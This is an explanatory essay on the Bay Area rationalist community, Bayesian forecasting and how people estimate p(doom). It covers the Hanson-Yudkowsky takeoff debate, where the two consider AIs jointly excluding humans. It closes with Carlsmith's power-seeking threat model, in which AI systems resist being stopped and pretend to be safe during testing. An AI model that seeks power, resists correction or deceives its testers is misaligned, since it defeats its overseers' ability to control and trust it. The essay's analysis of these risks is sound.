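# The Bay Area Rationalist Community and the Spread of Personal Estimates of AI Doom

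## How the rationalist community formed

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe. This means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control over what happens to them. People differ over which outcome they mean, by what date, and under what conditions, so two people who give the same figure may still disagree.

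The habit of quoting a personal probability of AI doom comes from the rationalist community, which formed in the 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and later Slate Star Codex. The community settled largely in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to notice their own biases and to hold each belief only as firmly as the evidence allows. The movement has no connection with the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz.

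A few other terms come up often. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person at nearly all of them. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it overlaps with the rationalist community.

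### Before the forum

The community traces back to Extropians, a 1990s mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology. One early member, who wrote the memoir *My recollection of how this all got started*, found the list in the late 1990s, probably through an interest in nanobots or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had written the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, was posting there. The singularity here means the point at which machines smarter than people make the future impossible to foresee. Yudkowsky complained that most people could not think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already knew, and he started a separate list, SL4, for the most shocking level.

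The first email on the SL4 mailing list went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. In July of that year, Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A main topic on SL4 was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. One list member who later wrote a memoir eventually agreed with him, but others never did.

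The worry about AI preceded the writing about reasoning by most of a decade. Yudkowsky began that writing out of frustration with how people received the worry. He tried to teach people on the list to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and the memoirist remembers failing to apply it so badly in one exchange that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to the subject. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he then went largely quiet to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the thinking skills that such research needs. He meant to continue until there was a self-sustaining culture that could supply new researchers.

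In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that after years of getting bogged down he had taken up the job of "creating rationalists". He accepted that many of them would not care about his project, since atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana could use the same skills. By 2011 he was also giving a financial reason for this work, saying that a charity for AI research cannot compete with one for sick kittens unless donors have heard of scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel about as much for a few victims as for a great many.

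The dates support these participants' recollections, although people do simplify their motives in hindsight. Yudkowsky had the essay, the mailing list and the institute in place by 2000, but he did not begin blogging about bias until November 2006, when Overcoming Bias started with him and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, as its main writers.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden takeoff

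In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how abruptly AI might surpass people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, which are still the best place to see what the community disagreed about before anyone spoke of p(doom).

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it can take over the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The next day he offered a real case. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. He led a team on that plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson asked what odds would have been reasonable for that team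 taking over the world. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users, so a brilliant team with a head start does not get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky expected some AI to do that, in a process he called "FOOM". He expected the rise to take weeks or hours and to happen in a single system, which would then be able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

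The mechanism is recursion. Suppose people ask an AI that uses method X to store and retrieve memories to invent a better method. If it succeeds, it can adopt the new method itself and tackle the next problem with a better mind. Humans have never done this. Writing and science changed what people know and how they look for knowledge, but they didn't change the brain itself.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, y = m·t, from $10 to $20 to $30. If the owner reinvests it, the growth at each moment depends on how much has accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially. In general, he said, adding recursion turns y = f(t) into dy/dt = f(y).

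Yudkowsky applied the same step to a process that is already exponential. In his example, chip engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and the engineers are themselves software running on their own chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings take 36 months in total. In his notation, with y as the working time the engineers have experienced, dy/dt = e^y, and the solution y = −ln(C − t) goes to infinity at the finite time C. He wanted to show how strongly a feedback loop can change the shape of a curve. He did not think this would happen, because physical limits would stop it, and he called the scenario unrealistic in other ways too.

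Yudkowsky acknowledged that recursive self-improvement can also stall. A compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) can optimize itself once, gain some speed, and never improve again. Eurisko, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving. He claimed that a self-improving AI should either stall or improve explosively, because steady progress at a human pace would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. He argued from evolution that explosive improvement was possible. Human brains are only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our body size, and natural selection, which has no insight, got from chimpanzee intelligence to ours without meeting any apparent barrier. This shows that progress was possible up to the human level, but not how much further it could go. Yudkowsky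 conceded that design guided by insight might face diminishing returns where evolution had not.

Hanson thought historical trends gave reason to watch, within the next century, for a transition lasting several years to a world growth rate a hundred or a thousand times faster. But he found the growth mathematics unpersuasive, because the equation runs to infinity only when it includes two factors that speed each other up and leaves out diminishing returns. In real economies, dozens of factors speed one another up while others hold them back, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth.

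Hanson objected mainly to the word "local". He distinguished a system's architecture, its few deep design choices, from its content, the many small pieces within it. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and developers share standards and trade content, the whole industry may advance quickly without any one project getting far ahead. A single project would need a long run of powerful architectural insights to do that. Hanson thought that even twenty insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness for a total gain of about a millionfold, would fall far short. In his view, AI researchers kept recombining a few old architectures in systems that had far too little content.

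Estimates of the danger depend heavily on how fast a single AI could gain power. If one AI can go from unnoticed to unstoppable in weeks, nobody gets a chance to correct it, and people can't infer much from its early behavior about how it will act once it is powerful, so its makers have to get its values right beforehand. In Hanson's view, developers and their insurers test products and pay for the harm those products do, much as the owner of a pit bull should, and AIs have their own reasons to preserve the property rights that keep the peace among them.

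Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had only argued that AIs would not outrun *each other*. As a group they could still outrun humans, and then agree to exclude the slow, defenseless humans from the system. Hanson answered that it would be far from easy for the AIs to coordinate an extermination while keeping intact the institutions they themselves relied on. This exchange, in the comments under one of Hanson's last posts, may matter more for later p(doom) figures than the growth equations, because it shows how a person can entirely reject a sudden takeoff, or FOOM, and still expect humanity to lose.

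Neither man persuaded the other. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was filling the future with black boxes that behaved like cheaper humans, and refusing to look inside them. Hanson distrusted abstractions not yet tested against experience. Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky described wearing himself out on a walk by asking what he thought he knew about AI insights, and why. Readers learned a way of disagreeing as well as a view about AI. Scott Alexander, who had found the community a few months earlier and became its best-known blogger after Yudkowsky, recalled in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of people followed the argument.

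### LessWrong and the move to Berkeley

Yudkowsky's posts from 2006 to 2009 became known as the Sequences, because he meant people to read them in order. They cover probability, cognitive bias, evolution, physics and much else, and in 2015 they came out as an ebook. Bensinger, in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a LessWrong reference page about the book, presents it as an introduction to the ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI and substantial parts of effective altruism. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used the posts to seed LessWrong, a forum where anyone could write, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. (Contributors to the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, put the founding in early March.)

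Some of LessWrong's first users came from SL4. Many later users came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky serialized from 2010 to 2015. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through it. The forum's traffic was modest, peaking at over 15,000 pageviews a day.

Meanwhile, rationalists were moving to the Bay Area. MIRI was in Berkeley, and in 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality opened there to teach the community's techniques in workshops. The technology industry had jobs for the community's members, who were largely programmers and engineers. It also had donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, who gave MIRI more than $1 million. Others then came because of the people already there. The memoirist, whose case seems typical, moved to Berkeley, took a room in a group house with another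 SL4 veteran, worked at a startup during the week and went to rationalist parties at weekends. The memoirist was also surprised by how poorly many people in the community reasoned.

The move hurt the forum. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting, which LessWrong's own history attributes partly to the growth of the in-person community. Alexander started Slate Star Codex that year and took much of the readership with him. Yudkowsky gradually left too. LessWrong's history attributes this to his AI research and the EA Forum's to his fan fiction; he was doing both. By 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been, and some people declared the site dead. According to *A brief history of LessWrong*, a team under Oliver Habryka took over in 2017 and relaunched the site on new software late that year. Activity then recovered. The team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and now also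 runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in a former Berkeley inn. The memoirist thinks the decline helped the community, because members had to stop relying on Yudkowsky and organize themselves.

### Where the community ends

Effective altruism, which took its name in 2011, grew alongside the rationalist community and drew on the same people. In a 2014 survey, 31% of effective altruists said they had first heard of it through LessWrong. By 2020 that share had dropped to 8.2%, as effective altruism found other ways to recruit. In a 2016 LessWrong survey, 664 of 3,060 respondents (21.7%) called themselves effective altruists. The memoirist did not think the movement was for them until it "started to eat AI safety", and after about a year gave in and accepted the label.

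The community has no membership list, so any statement about what "the rationalists" believe, including about AI doom, depends on who is counted as one. Some people call themselves "rationalist-adjacent". Others say "post-rationalist", usually meaning that they were once part of the community but found it dogmatic or too focused on what can be measured. Several current and former members have called parts of it cult-like. A splinter group, the Zizians, became notorious in 2025 over suspected involvement in several killings. LessWrong and rationalist meetups had already banned its members by then.

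### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 paper, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile P. Torres placed rationalism in a group of seven ideologies, which they abbreviated as TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a vision of humanity spreading through the universe and remaking it), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices). They argue that the group descends from eugenics, the early twentieth-century program of improving humanity through selective breeding.

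*Whose Safety?*, a 2026 paper by Silva and Serena Oduro, restates and endorses the case. According to the paper, members of the bundle adopted the first eugenicists' ideas about IQ and dream of an artificial mind more rational than any human. As in a religion, they envision both a utopia and an apocalypse, since a technology able to remake existence could also end it, and the threat spurs them to build it first. Because they sum welfare over all of humanity, present and future, harm to one group, such as Black people, looks minor to them next to extinction.

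Members themselves trace the community from the Extropians to SL4 to LessWrong, and that history is undisputed. A link further back to eugenics is much harder to establish. LessWrong attracted some followers of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement, and with them some discussion of eugenics. Yudkowsky strongly rejected neoreaction, and only 28 of the 3,060 people in the 2016 survey identified with it. However, that figure does not show what the other respondents thought about intelligence and heredity.

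Silva and Oduro add evidence on the neglect of present harms. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Some of that gap comes from the method, which put each paper in one class and defined ethics as the study of harms such as discrimination. The count also covers what safety researchers publish, so it is not evidence about how the field began.

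James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied to Gebru and Torres's thesis in 2023, before the full paper appeared. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and objected that it lumps together movements with different politics and overlooks transhumanism's left wing. Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave a different answer to the complaint about priorities. Asked about harms such as biometric surveillance, he said that other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. Silva and Oduro quote the remark as an example of the attitude they object to. His reply is persuasive only to someone who already thinks extinction is reasonably likely, and Gebru and Torres's genealogy cannot settle whether extinction is likely, even if every detail of it is right.

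## Stating beliefs as probabilities

When asked whether AI will wipe out humanity, most people answer with a word such as "unlikely", while rationalists try to give a number. This number is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A credence depends on what a person knows, so two people can hold different credences about the same event without either having made a mistake.

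School textbooks mostly reserve probability for events that can be repeated. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white one is 40%, and a doubter can check by drawing a hundred times and counting the white balls. Forecasts about the next century can't be checked this way because it will happen only once. Rationalists hold that the same arithmetic applies to beliefs about one-time events, and that people can get better at estimating these probabilities with practice.

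### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, which Yudkowsky had tried to teach on the SL4 list, is easiest to apply in odds. To turn a probability P into odds, divide it by the probability that the claim is false: O = P/(1 − P). A credence of 1% becomes odds of 1:99. When new evidence arrives, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

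new odds = old odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose a person gives a claim a 1% probability and then meets evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%, so the claim is still very likely false. A second, independent piece of evidence just as strong would bring the odds to 100:99, slightly better than even. Two newspaper reports of the same rumor would not be independent, so they would count as one piece of evidence.

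In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, a January 2008 post, Yudkowsky works through an example in which all the probabilities are known. Someone rolls a die, and a bell then rings with 20% probability if the die shows a one and 10% probability if it shows anything else. If the bell rings, the odds of a one double from 1:5 to 2:5, a probability of about 29%. For a claim about the future of AI, a person has to guess both the starting odds and how much the evidence should shift them. Bayes' rule can keep those guesses consistent with one another but can't make them accurate.

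### Why 0 and 1 are off limits

Yudkowsky's main point in that post was that nobody should give a claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A probability of 0 means odds of 0, and 0 multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still 0, so a person who starts there can never change their mind. A probability of 1 means infinite odds, and no finite amount of evidence can raise a person's odds to infinity or bring them back down.

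He preferred to put the odds on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, as the physicist E. T. Jaynes had recommended. Evidence that is ten times likelier if a claim is true than if it is false adds 10 decibels, and evidence that is a hundred times likelier adds 20. A claim with a probability of 0.0001 sits at about −40 decibels, so adding 20 raises it to −20, or a probability of about 1%. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999 look almost identical but are 10 decibels apart, while 0.502 and 0.503 differ by only about 0.02 decibels. The distance between two probabilities on this scale is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other, and reaching certainty would take an infinite amount.

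Dropping 0 and 1 altogether conflicts with standard probability theory, which needs the chances of all possible outcomes to add up to 1. Yudkowsky admitted that mathematicians would have to derive some theorems again. He argued that even a rolled die isn't certain to show one of its six faces, because it might land on its edge. The practical rule against giving any claim about the world a probability of 0 or 1 doesn't require changing the mathematics, and statisticians knew it as Cromwell's rule long before LessWrong. Under this rule, a rationalist who finds AI doom absurd is still expected to say how small the chance is.

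### Scoring a forecast

A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is a weak test of forecasting skill. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference, (p − o)², between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 90% forecast scores 0.01 and a 60% forecast scores 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.36. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

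Bold forecasts therefore win when they are right, which might seem to encourage exaggeration. It doesn't. Take a person who really believes 60%. If they say 60%, they expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If they say 90%, they expect 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. In general, a person who believes q and says p expects

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the probability the person states, and it is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper". Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not strictly proper. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying so, but only 0.40 for claiming to be certain it will happen.

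### Practice and results

The simplest exercise is to write down predictions with probabilities and later count how many came true. PredictionBook, a website popular with early LessWrong users, let anyone keep such records. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, used a spreadsheet and reported the results in *Calibration of a thousand predictions*. Over four years she recorded guesses about such things as whether a friend would seem sad or whether lunch would include fish. For the 630 predictions that mostly didn't concern her own behavior, her average error across eleven levels of confidence was just under 3 percentage points. For example, she gave 45 events a probability near 40%, which implied that about 17 would happen, and 18 did.

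Grace was astonished at how well she had done, because she had felt as if she were making up the numbers. Some of her intuitions were about which digits the answer should contain. She did much worse at predicting her own behavior, and including those 370 predictions raised her average error to 6.25 points. The few PredictionBook users she could find with more than a thousand predictions were not hugely worse than she was. These are numerate people who chose to score their predictions for years, so their results don't show how well calibrated a newcomer would be. One reader replied that their calibration became quite accurate with a little practice but worsened after a few months without it.

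Bets serve a similar purpose. Someone who claims to be 90% sure should be willing to risk nearly $9 to win $1, and people offered such a bet often discover they are less sure than they said.

Scott Alexander has published predictions every year since 2014, on topics including elections, stock prices and his friends' relationships, and he scores them publicly. He converts every forecast below 50% to its opposite, so a 10% chance that something will happen counts as a 90% chance that it won't. His scores for 2020 and 2021 are in *2020 Predictions* and *Grading My 2021 Predictions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blog that replaced Slate Star Codex.

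| Stated confidence | Correct in 2020 | Correct in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 9 (22%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| 60% | 8 of 16 (50%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| 70% | 15 of 21 (71%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| 80% | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| 90% | 16 of 19 (84%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |

The top row means little, because a 50% forecast could just as well be worded as its opposite. If Alexander had reversed the wording of those nine predictions for 2020, he would have got seven right. The other rows show that he was overconfident in 2020 and fairly well calibrated in 2021. Most of his 2020 errors came from two misjudgments, about how long COVID lockdowns would last and about a dispute with the *New York Times* that upset his plans for the blog. Each made many predictions wrong at once, which is why a hundred related forecasts are a much weaker test of calibration than a hundred independent ones.

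Alexander also wondered whether 2020 should count against him. If most years are normal and a few are very strange, a forecaster who is well calibrated over the long run will look slightly underconfident in normal years and badly overconfident in strange ones. For the same reason, good scores in a run of ordinary years can't show whether a forecaster has allowed enough for extraordinary events.

Each year the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said which of Alexander's predictions he would buy or sell at the probabilities Alexander gave. In *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions*, he called calibration only a small part of predicting well. *Scott Alexander 2021 predictions market prices resolution*, by the LessWrong user Simon M, compared both men with betting markets on 19 questions from 2021. Mowshowitz and the markets scored about the same, and both did better than Alexander, although Mowshowitz had seen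 Alexander's numbers first. A commenter then noticed that one of the scoring formulas was faulty. It rewarded confident right answers without limit and didn't penalize confident wrong ones, so the best strategy would have been to answer 0 or 1 every time.

### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, a site two physicists founded in 2015, thousands of users forecast the same questions. The site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) calculated a Brier score of 0.084 for this community forecast over 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. For comparison, someone who always says 90% and is right nine times in ten scores 0.09.

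The site's record on AI was less impressive. A critic had calculated a score of 0.237 on a small set of AI questions and called it close to chance. In 2023 Metaculus staff replied that the community had scored 0.207 on a larger set of 64. They noted that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores badly on questions that are hard to call, averaging about 0.24 when the true probability is 40%. They also simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on the same 64 questions, and it did worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This counters the charge that the crowd was guessing, but it also shows that 64 questions are too few to establish much.

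Scoring forecasts before their deadlines overstates how often the answer is yes. If a question asks whether something will happen by 2030, the answer can become yes at any time, but it can't be no until 2030 is over. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts about 2,018 events. Including 35 events that had resolved ahead of their deadlines raised the measured frequency of yes answers by 1.47 percentage points.

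On Manifold, users write their own questions and trade on them in play money. A share that pays 1 if the event happens and trades at 0.30 implies a probability of 30%. A user who thinks the probability is 50% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. In Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022*, Alexander gave Manifold a 30% chance of still being active at the end of that year, and it survived. Kalshi and Polymarket run similar markets with real money, and in 2026 these grew into a multi-billion-dollar industry.

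Alexander's yearly list meanwhile became a public contest. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* reported that a combined forecast, made with basic arithmetic from about 3,300 people's predictions, reliably beat all but a handful of them. In the 2025 contest, the best computer program came ninth out of 2,975 entrants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

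Forecasters of both kinds have nonetheless kept underestimating AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (autumn 2026), Alexander notes that top forecasters had that summer given AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. Some of the experts he spoke to saw nothing wrong with the forecasters' method. They argued that 5% events do happen, and that several years of misses are more like a single error because AI capabilities tend to rise together. Others suspected that the usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before and adjusts a little, works badly for AI. Either way, a good record of forecasting elections and wars is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

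Forecasting also gets harder further into the future. In a 2015 study, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the best performers in large forecasting tournaments, predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Estimates of AI catastrophe often extend decades ahead, and if a forecast of extinction came true, no one would be alive to score it.

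### Alexander's case for made-up numbers

In 2013 Alexander went to a class at the Center for Applied Rationality where the teacher asked students to suppose that a computer had a 5% chance of breaking down each month. One student refused, saying that he had no idea whether his computer would break and that any number would be made up. Alexander retold the exchange in a Slate Star Codex essay, *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). His first answer was that even a bad guess carries information. If the true figure is 20%, a guess of 5% is off by a factor of four but still far better than a random number between 0 and 100.

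He thought the more serious rival was ordinary intuition, and he illustrated this with a well-known puzzle about breast cancer. In its standard version, 1% of the women screened have cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. Most doctors estimate that a woman who tests positive has around an 80% chance of cancer. The right answer is quick to calculate in odds form. Prior odds of 1:99 multiplied by 80/9.6 are about 8.3:99, which is a probability of 7.8%.

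Suppose a doctor can't remember how common the disease is and guesses 3%. The same calculation gives about 20%. Although her guess is three times the true rate, her answer is still much closer to the correct one than those of her colleagues who trusted their instincts. Alexander also cited evidence that people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. He argued that a feeling can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but an invented number rarely would be.

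He wanted the calculation as a second opinion and didn't recommend simply obeying the result. Someone who trusts arithmetic on invented numbers can end up giving everything they own to a cult that promises a large enough reward, and common sense is good at preventing that.

Several readers objected in the comments. James Goulding argued that if someone says "a fairly small chance", listeners understand that the speaker hasn't looked into it, while 0.05 sounds as if it came from a technical manual. Alexander agreed that people should label invented numbers as invented. Another reader wanted everyone who makes up a number to test how much changing it would change the conclusion. Both precautions are sensible, but people can easily drop the label when they repeat someone else's figure.

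Alexander returned to the subject before the 2024 US election, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. This time he argued that numbers communicate likelihood more clearly than words. Landing people on Pluto by 2050 and landing them in the Andromeda galaxy are both "very unlikely", but nobody thinks they are equally unlikely. The word "unlikely" also covers both a 5% chance and a 25% chance, though a space agency might act quite differently on each. He also cited studies in which the best forecasters' precise estimates, such as 23%, were more accurate than the same estimates rounded to 20%.

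### Yudkowsky's case against them

Five years before Alexander's essay, on 23 July 2008, Yudkowsky published *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, which advised against inventing probabilities without a decent basis. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. He argued that a baseball player catches a ball using skills the brain already has, and would do worse by calculating a probability for each place it might land.

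He was criticizing an argument he had heard at a conference. It concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator then about to start up near Geneva. Physicists had published papers showing that it couldn't destroy the world. A speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers contained an error, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if they did. Multiplying the two gives at least a one in a million chance of destruction, which is alarming when everyone's life is at stake.

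Yudkowsky accepted that the papers might be wrong. He objected to the figures because they made shaky reasoning seem authoritative and suggested that another physics paper might lower the risk. He said no paper could, since the same argument would apply to any paper. He proposed instead debating the general question of whether to ban every physics experiment whose safety argument might contain a mistake.

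He knew this left him inconsistent. A lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have frightened him more than the collider did. Yet he didn't believe he could make a million statements that he was as sure of as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He left the conflict unresolved because forcing the two beliefs to agree wouldn't make either of them true.

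Philosophers illustrate the problem with inconsistent credences using a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance will pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth $1 if it rains and the other worth $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get $1 back. Yudkowsky replied that people lack the computing power to avoid every such trap, and that accuracy matters more. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, notes in Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* that the theorems behind these arguments only require people to act as if they had consistent probabilities, not to write them down.

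The two essays conflict less than their titles suggest. In the mammogram problem, the doctor guesses one number and takes the others from data, and Yudkowsky too said that any numerical foundation is likely to beat a vague feeling. In the collider argument, every number was a guess. The essays disagree about whether a bare intuition is worth turning into a number. Grace's results favor Alexander on everyday questions. Yudkowsky had warned that events a person calls "one in a thousand" won't happen one time in a thousand. Grace's spreadsheet can't test that, because even a thousand well-calibrated predictions at that level would produce only about one hit. Estimates of AI doom resemble the collider argument more than the mammogram problem, and Yudkowsky later also objected to people exchanging p(doom) figures.

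### Uncertainty without a single number

Some critics think the problem is more basic than inaccurate guesses. *The reluctance to give probabilities* (2008), a blog post, compares the probability that a fair coin will land heads with the probability that the world's greatest wrestler will beat the world's greatest boxer, if you know nothing that favors either. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa held that both answers should be 50%. Most people will give that answer for the coin but would rather not give a number for the fight.

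Some philosophers argue, reasonably, that the evidence may support only a range, such as 20% to 80%, and they call such beliefs imprecise probabilities. Suppose a wrestler is fighting a boxer, and someone can't choose between $100 if the wrestler wins and $100 if the boxer wins. If they thought each man had exactly a 50% chance, raising the prize for a wrestler win to $101 should settle it. If they still can't decide, they don't have an exact credence of 50%. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, rejected the whole approach. He wrote in *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008) that he had once wanted to express every belief as a probability, but had come to think that the calculus of probability couldn't be a guide to life.

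Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and isn't meant to describe how much a person knows. He gives a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose results someone has arbitrarily labeled heads and tails. Ordinary language works the same way. "No" is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which many good studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. People can ask separately how much evidence supports an answer.

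Bayesians can also show how the knowledge behind two equal credences differs, by how each credence responds to evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and the two are equally likely. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50%, as with a fair coin. After one head, the chance of another rises to 58%, while for the fair coin it stays at 50%. Goulding made a similar point in a comment on Alexander's 2013 essay, citing Jaynes, and concluded that people should keep vague words for credences that new evidence would easily change. A Bayesian can instead give the number and say how easily it would change.

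A range can also be too wide to guide a decision. If a bet is worth taking only when the chance of winning is above 40%, someone with a credence of "20% to 80%" can't use that range to decide whether to take it, yet they must still either take it or decline.

The Bayesian reply is weakest in explaining where the first number comes from. Alexander says that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. But that figure depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If the only outcomes are destruction and survival, each gets a half. If there is a third outcome, in which people survive but permanently lose control, each gets a third. Alexander answers that nobody is that ignorant, because we know that most technologies have not destroyed the world, which argues for starting low. He concedes, though, that counting technologies isn't enough, because AI is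 more likely to end the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is.

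## How a person arrives at a number for AI catastrophe

Many people who give a p(doom) never calculate one. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, how likely she was to die from AI before 2100, and she said about 20%, off the top of her head. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that the chance of disaster within a year of human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. Both answers come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that there is no standard method for working out such a figure.

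A few people have explained how they reached their numbers. The examples below date from 2021 to 2024 and are useful mainly for their methods, because several of these people have since changed their figures or made new statements.

### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether it happened.

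He was worried about AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and would understand what they could gain from having power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system like this has a reason to seek it. If its goals are bad, it also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the effort.

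Carlsmith split the story into six steps. He gave each one a conditional probability, which here means its probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives the chance that every step happens:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
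| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

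The first figure was his own forecast of AI progress, and he invited readers with a different forecast to substitute theirs. He left a 20% chance that companies would lack strong incentives to build systems that plan, because they might get the work done with collections of specialized tools that don't. He found the difficulty of alignment much harder to judge. It seemed very difficult to him to build a system that would never seek power, but a developer only needs one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet. Testing should also expose many bad systems, unless they successfully pretend to be safe.

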